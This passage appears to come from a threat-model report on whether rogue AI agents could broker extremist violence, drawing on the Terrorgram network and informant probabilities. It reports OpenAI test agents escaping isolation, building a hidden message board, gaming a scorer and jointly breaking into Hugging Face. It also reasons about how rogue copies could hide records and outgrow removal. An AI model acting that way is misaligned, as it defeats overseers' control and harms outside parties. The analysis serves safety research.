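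In leaderless resistance, attackers give up most of what a broker could offer. Nobody can pair a person who has equipment with one who has skill, or call off an attack that would embarrass the movement. The attacks that remain possible are mostly those a person can manage alone. Such attacks suit people who have a local model for advice, and they make an outside broker less necessary.

### The Terrorgram Collective

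Terrorgram was a network of neo-Nazi channels and chat groups on Telegram. A smaller group within it, the Terrorgram Collective, produced propaganda and instructions for attacks. Prosecutors said its leaders wanted to start a race war and bring down the government.

The network linked people who did different jobs for it. According to Longreads' *How a Global Online Network of White Supremacists Groomed a Teen* (2025), a leader named Beňadik created at least five channels and two chat groups, one of which attracted nearly 5,000 subscribers. Matthew Allison, a convenience store worker and DJ in Idaho, told reporters that he had edited a film celebrating 105 white terrorists. Dallas Humber, in California, narrated it. Prosecutors have charged another alleged member, Noah Lamb, over his work on a list of people to assassinate, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Member of Transnational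 Terrorist Group Charged with Soliciting the Murder*. Many in the audience were isolated young men, and the propagandists urged them to kill.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader of Transnational Terrorist Group Sentenced to 30 Years in Prison* attributes three completed attacks abroad to people whom Humber and the collective led.

| Place | Target | Victims |
|---|---|---|
| Bratislava, Slovakia | LGBT bar | Three shot, two of whom died |
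| Aracruz, Brazil | Two schools | 11 shot, four of whom died |
| Eskişehir, Turkey | People outside a mosque | Five stabbed |

It also lists plots against energy facilities in New Jersey and Tennessee, and plans to assassinate officials in the United States and Australia.

Bandler, Thompson and Maldonado (2025), in *A “Goofy” DJ’s Secret Life*, connected 35 criminal cases to the network. They counted cases involving anyone who had posted in its chats, followed its accounts or belonged to a group whose leaders took part in it. Some of those people might have committed the same crimes without the network. The evidence of influence is stronger where there was direct contact. Prosecutors say Humber was communicating with the Aracruz attacker about a month before the attack, while he was still considering it.

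In each of the three completed attacks, one person acted alone. The network gave the attackers encouragement, instructions and the promise that others would honour them as "saints", but no accomplices. It therefore acted more like a remote handler than a broker.

Attempts to act with a partner went worse. Andrew Takhistov, an 18-year-old from New Jersey, allegedly planned to disable two electrical substations with a fellow extremist who turned out to be an undercover investigator. Brandon Russell, founder of the neo-Nazi group Atomwaffen Division, was also active on Terrorgram and plotted with Sarah Beth Clendaniel to black out Baltimore. He put her in touch with a supposed helper who was an FBI informant, much as an Islamic State handler had introduced Jalloh to one. Courts convicted both Russell and Clendaniel.

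### After the leaders' arrests

In September 2024 American prosecutors charged Humber and Allison with soliciting hate crimes and the murder of federal officials, and with conspiring to provide material support to terrorists. These charges did not require proof that either had taken part in an attack. Humber later pleaded guilty to all the charges against her, and in December 2025 a judge sentenced her to 30 years in prison. Allison pleaded not guilty, and his lawyers deny that he led a terrorist organisation. They say the chats were mostly chaotic, with no recognised leader. The Los Angeles Times (2025) described his role as alleged when it reported Humber's sentence.

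The network survived the arrest of an earlier leader, and Humber and Allison had become leaders by 2022, according to Courthouse News. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, concludes in *Dismantling digital terror* (2025) that a series of later arrests had effectively dissolved the network by late 2024, although it continues to inspire violence. ProPublica also credits reforms by Telegram, and reports that experts expect white supremacists to find another platform.

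Prison does not always end a leader's contacts either. Raw Story's *‘Ruthless neo-Nazi terrorist’ grooms new attackers from inside jail* (2025) reports the US government's claim that Humber kept coordinating with attackers by letter, phone and video call while she awaited sentencing. The 764 network splintered and kept spreading after the arrest of its founder, who is serving 80 years, according to The Cipher Brief's *I've Tracked Terrorist Networks for Decades. I've Never Seen Anything Like 764*.

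A rogue agent's immunity from arrest would help a network like Terrorgram, which depended on a few prolific people, more than it would help one like 764, whose members need little direction. Even in Terrorgram, an agent could more easily take over producing propaganda than replace the personal standing that leaders such as Beňadik had built up.

### What each additional person costs

Every person who joins a plot is another who might inform on it or simply talk. Suppose each has a 10% chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that all n people stay silent is 0.9 multiplied by itself n times, so the chance that at least one does not is

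1 − 0.9ⁿ

For five people this is 41%, and for ten it is 65%. The 10% rate is invented, and independence is assumed. The table also gives results for other rates.

| Chance that each person exposes the plot | Two people | Five people | Ten people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 10% | 18% |
| 10% | 19% | 41% | 65% |
| 30% | 51% | 83% | 97% |

People in the same plot are unlikely to behave independently. Close friends may all keep quiet out of loyalty, and one person's arrest may frighten the others into confessing. If each of five people has a 10% chance of exposing the plot, the chance that at least one does is between 10%, if they always all talk or all stay silent, and 50%, if no two of them ever both talk. If they behaved independently, it would be about 41%.

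The assumed rate of informing matters more than the assumption that members inform independently. A rate of 10% is probably too low for strangers whom an agent has introduced online, because unknown contacts who offer help often work for the police. In Germany, the far-right group Gruppe S formed on the internet in September 2019. Police arrested 12 men the following February, and a thirteenth participant had been informing on them. For 13 people at 10% each, the formula gives a 75% chance of at least one informant.

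Suppose each of five people, acting alone, has a 10% chance of being exposed and, if he isn't, a 10% chance of carrying out an attack. The five would then carry out 0.45 attacks on average. If they form one team instead, the chance that none of them is exposed is 59%, and the team would then need a 76% chance of success to match that average. Brokering could still increase the number of attacks if none of the five could carry one out alone, or increase the harm if the joint attack were far deadlier. It makes little sense for people who could each carry out a stabbing alone.

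### Keeping participants apart

A broker could try to limit the damage from informers by keeping participants from learning about one another. Suppose ten people work in five separate pairs, and each person has a 10% chance of exposing what they know. The chance that at least one person does so is still 65%, but each informer can expose only their own pair, so about four of the five pairs would remain hidden on average.

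This separation has drawbacks for the attackers. People who never meet can't check each other's claims or settle misunderstandings, and they depend on the broker to tell them whether everyone else has done their part. Anything one person makes for another to use also has to pass between them.

The broker knows about everybody, so its records are a shared point of failure. A rogue agent would therefore become more dangerous to deal with as it gained the contacts that make it useful as a broker. If half of all exposures led the police to the broker's records (another invented figure), each participant would have a 5% chance of exposing the whole network. The chance that at least one did so would be 40% with ten participants and more than 99% with 100.

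Dividing the records among copies of the agent would limit how much the police could learn from any one copy, but it would also limit which people the agent could connect. One agent with records of 100 people has 4,950 possible pairs to choose from. Ten copies with records of ten different people each have only 450 in total if they share nothing. To recover the other matches, the copies would have to exchange information about their contacts, which would again let the police reach many people through one copy.

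Terrorgram was so open to outsiders that separation was almost impossible. Pete Simi, the sociologist who interviewed former white supremacists, got into one of its private groups in 2021 by sending a photograph of his son's forearm as proof that he was white. Authorities investigating Takhistov obtained more than 2,500 files of his chat history.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best evidence that AI agents can coordinate with one another comes from the break-in at Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how it happened. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluator METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their work.

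In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. The company meant to keep them isolated, but some discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared system. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using this improvised message board. About 1,200 eventually used it, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July.

Many of the agents had been given tasks that could not be completed as instructed. They were trying to fool the automated scorer, and they targeted Hugging Face to find clues about it. On 11 July, after one agent found a way in, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to help. About 700 agents joined the attack in all.

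The agents divided the work. One coordinator sent out hundreds of assignments, and nine of the 30 agents that the researchers sampled had received work traceable to it. Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances on the test, because the results might help the others. The coordination sometimes broke down in conflicts. After problems with impersonation, the agents devised a way to sign their messages. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability could not have. They also warn that they relied heavily on AI to analyse the records, which may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was.

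Copies of an agent can find each other, pool what they know and assign work without a human telling them to. This finding makes it more plausible that a rogue population acting as a broker could share information about its contacts. But these agents still belonged to OpenAI and ran on its computers, which is partly why they could find each other so easily.

The findings are much weaker evidence about coordinating people. About 95% of the agents were copies of one model, and most had the same goal. They were always available, and one agent could often check another's claim by repeating what it had done. Over 90% of those active on the board during the attack joined in, whereas Schuurman thinks that for each extremist who commits violence, hundreds do not. An agent that sacrificed itself for the group lost a test score, while a human accomplice might lose his life or spend decades in prison.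 He may also say he is ready when he has already decided not to come.

Some agents acted as recruiters, pressing others to take part in the risky experiments, which is the closest parallel to managing reluctant people. They chose agents with little time left on their own tasks and argued that these agents had nothing to lose. That argument would not work on someone with a family, and it could easily fail on other people too.

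The agents also shared a mistaken belief that the scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify them for cheating, so they put enormous effort into defeating this check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, no such check existed, and the agents could have got full marks with a trick they had discovered within hours. Copies of one model don't judge independently, so if one copy would trust a particular undercover officer, most of the others probably would too.

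### Whether many copies are harder to stop or easier to notice

OpenAI noticed its agents partly because there were so many of them. On 4 July, an earlier set of agents crashed the shared system by overloading it, and OpenAI began a security investigation the next day. It then switched to a fresh copy of the system, which erased the agents' messages. But noticing the traffic was not enough to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. After OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, new agents soon built another message board, and the attack came four days later.

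The attack faded on 12 July, when many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at once. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably shut them down. The next day, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. If rogue agents were running on thousands of hijacked machines, no single operator could stop them all, even by accident, and a new coordinator could take over when one disappeared.

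If each of 1,000 copies had a 1% chance of being found in any month, the authorities would find about ten a month. They would almost certainly know that the copies existed, but if the population could double every few days, it could grow far faster than they were removing it. Telegram had a similar problem with Terrorgram. Allison boasted in December 2021 that the company had banned 50 of his channels, and he kept opening new ones under slightly different names. The network collapsed only after the police arrested people.

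More copies would therefore make a population easier to notice and harder to eliminate. Being noticed may be the bigger problem for a population that introduces attackers to one another. Extremists who learn that the police have captured some copies would have a new reason to distrust the rest. The police could also leave a captured copy running and let it introduce extremists to undercover officers. A skilled accomplice caught this way would be harder to replace than the copy, which the population could replace within days.
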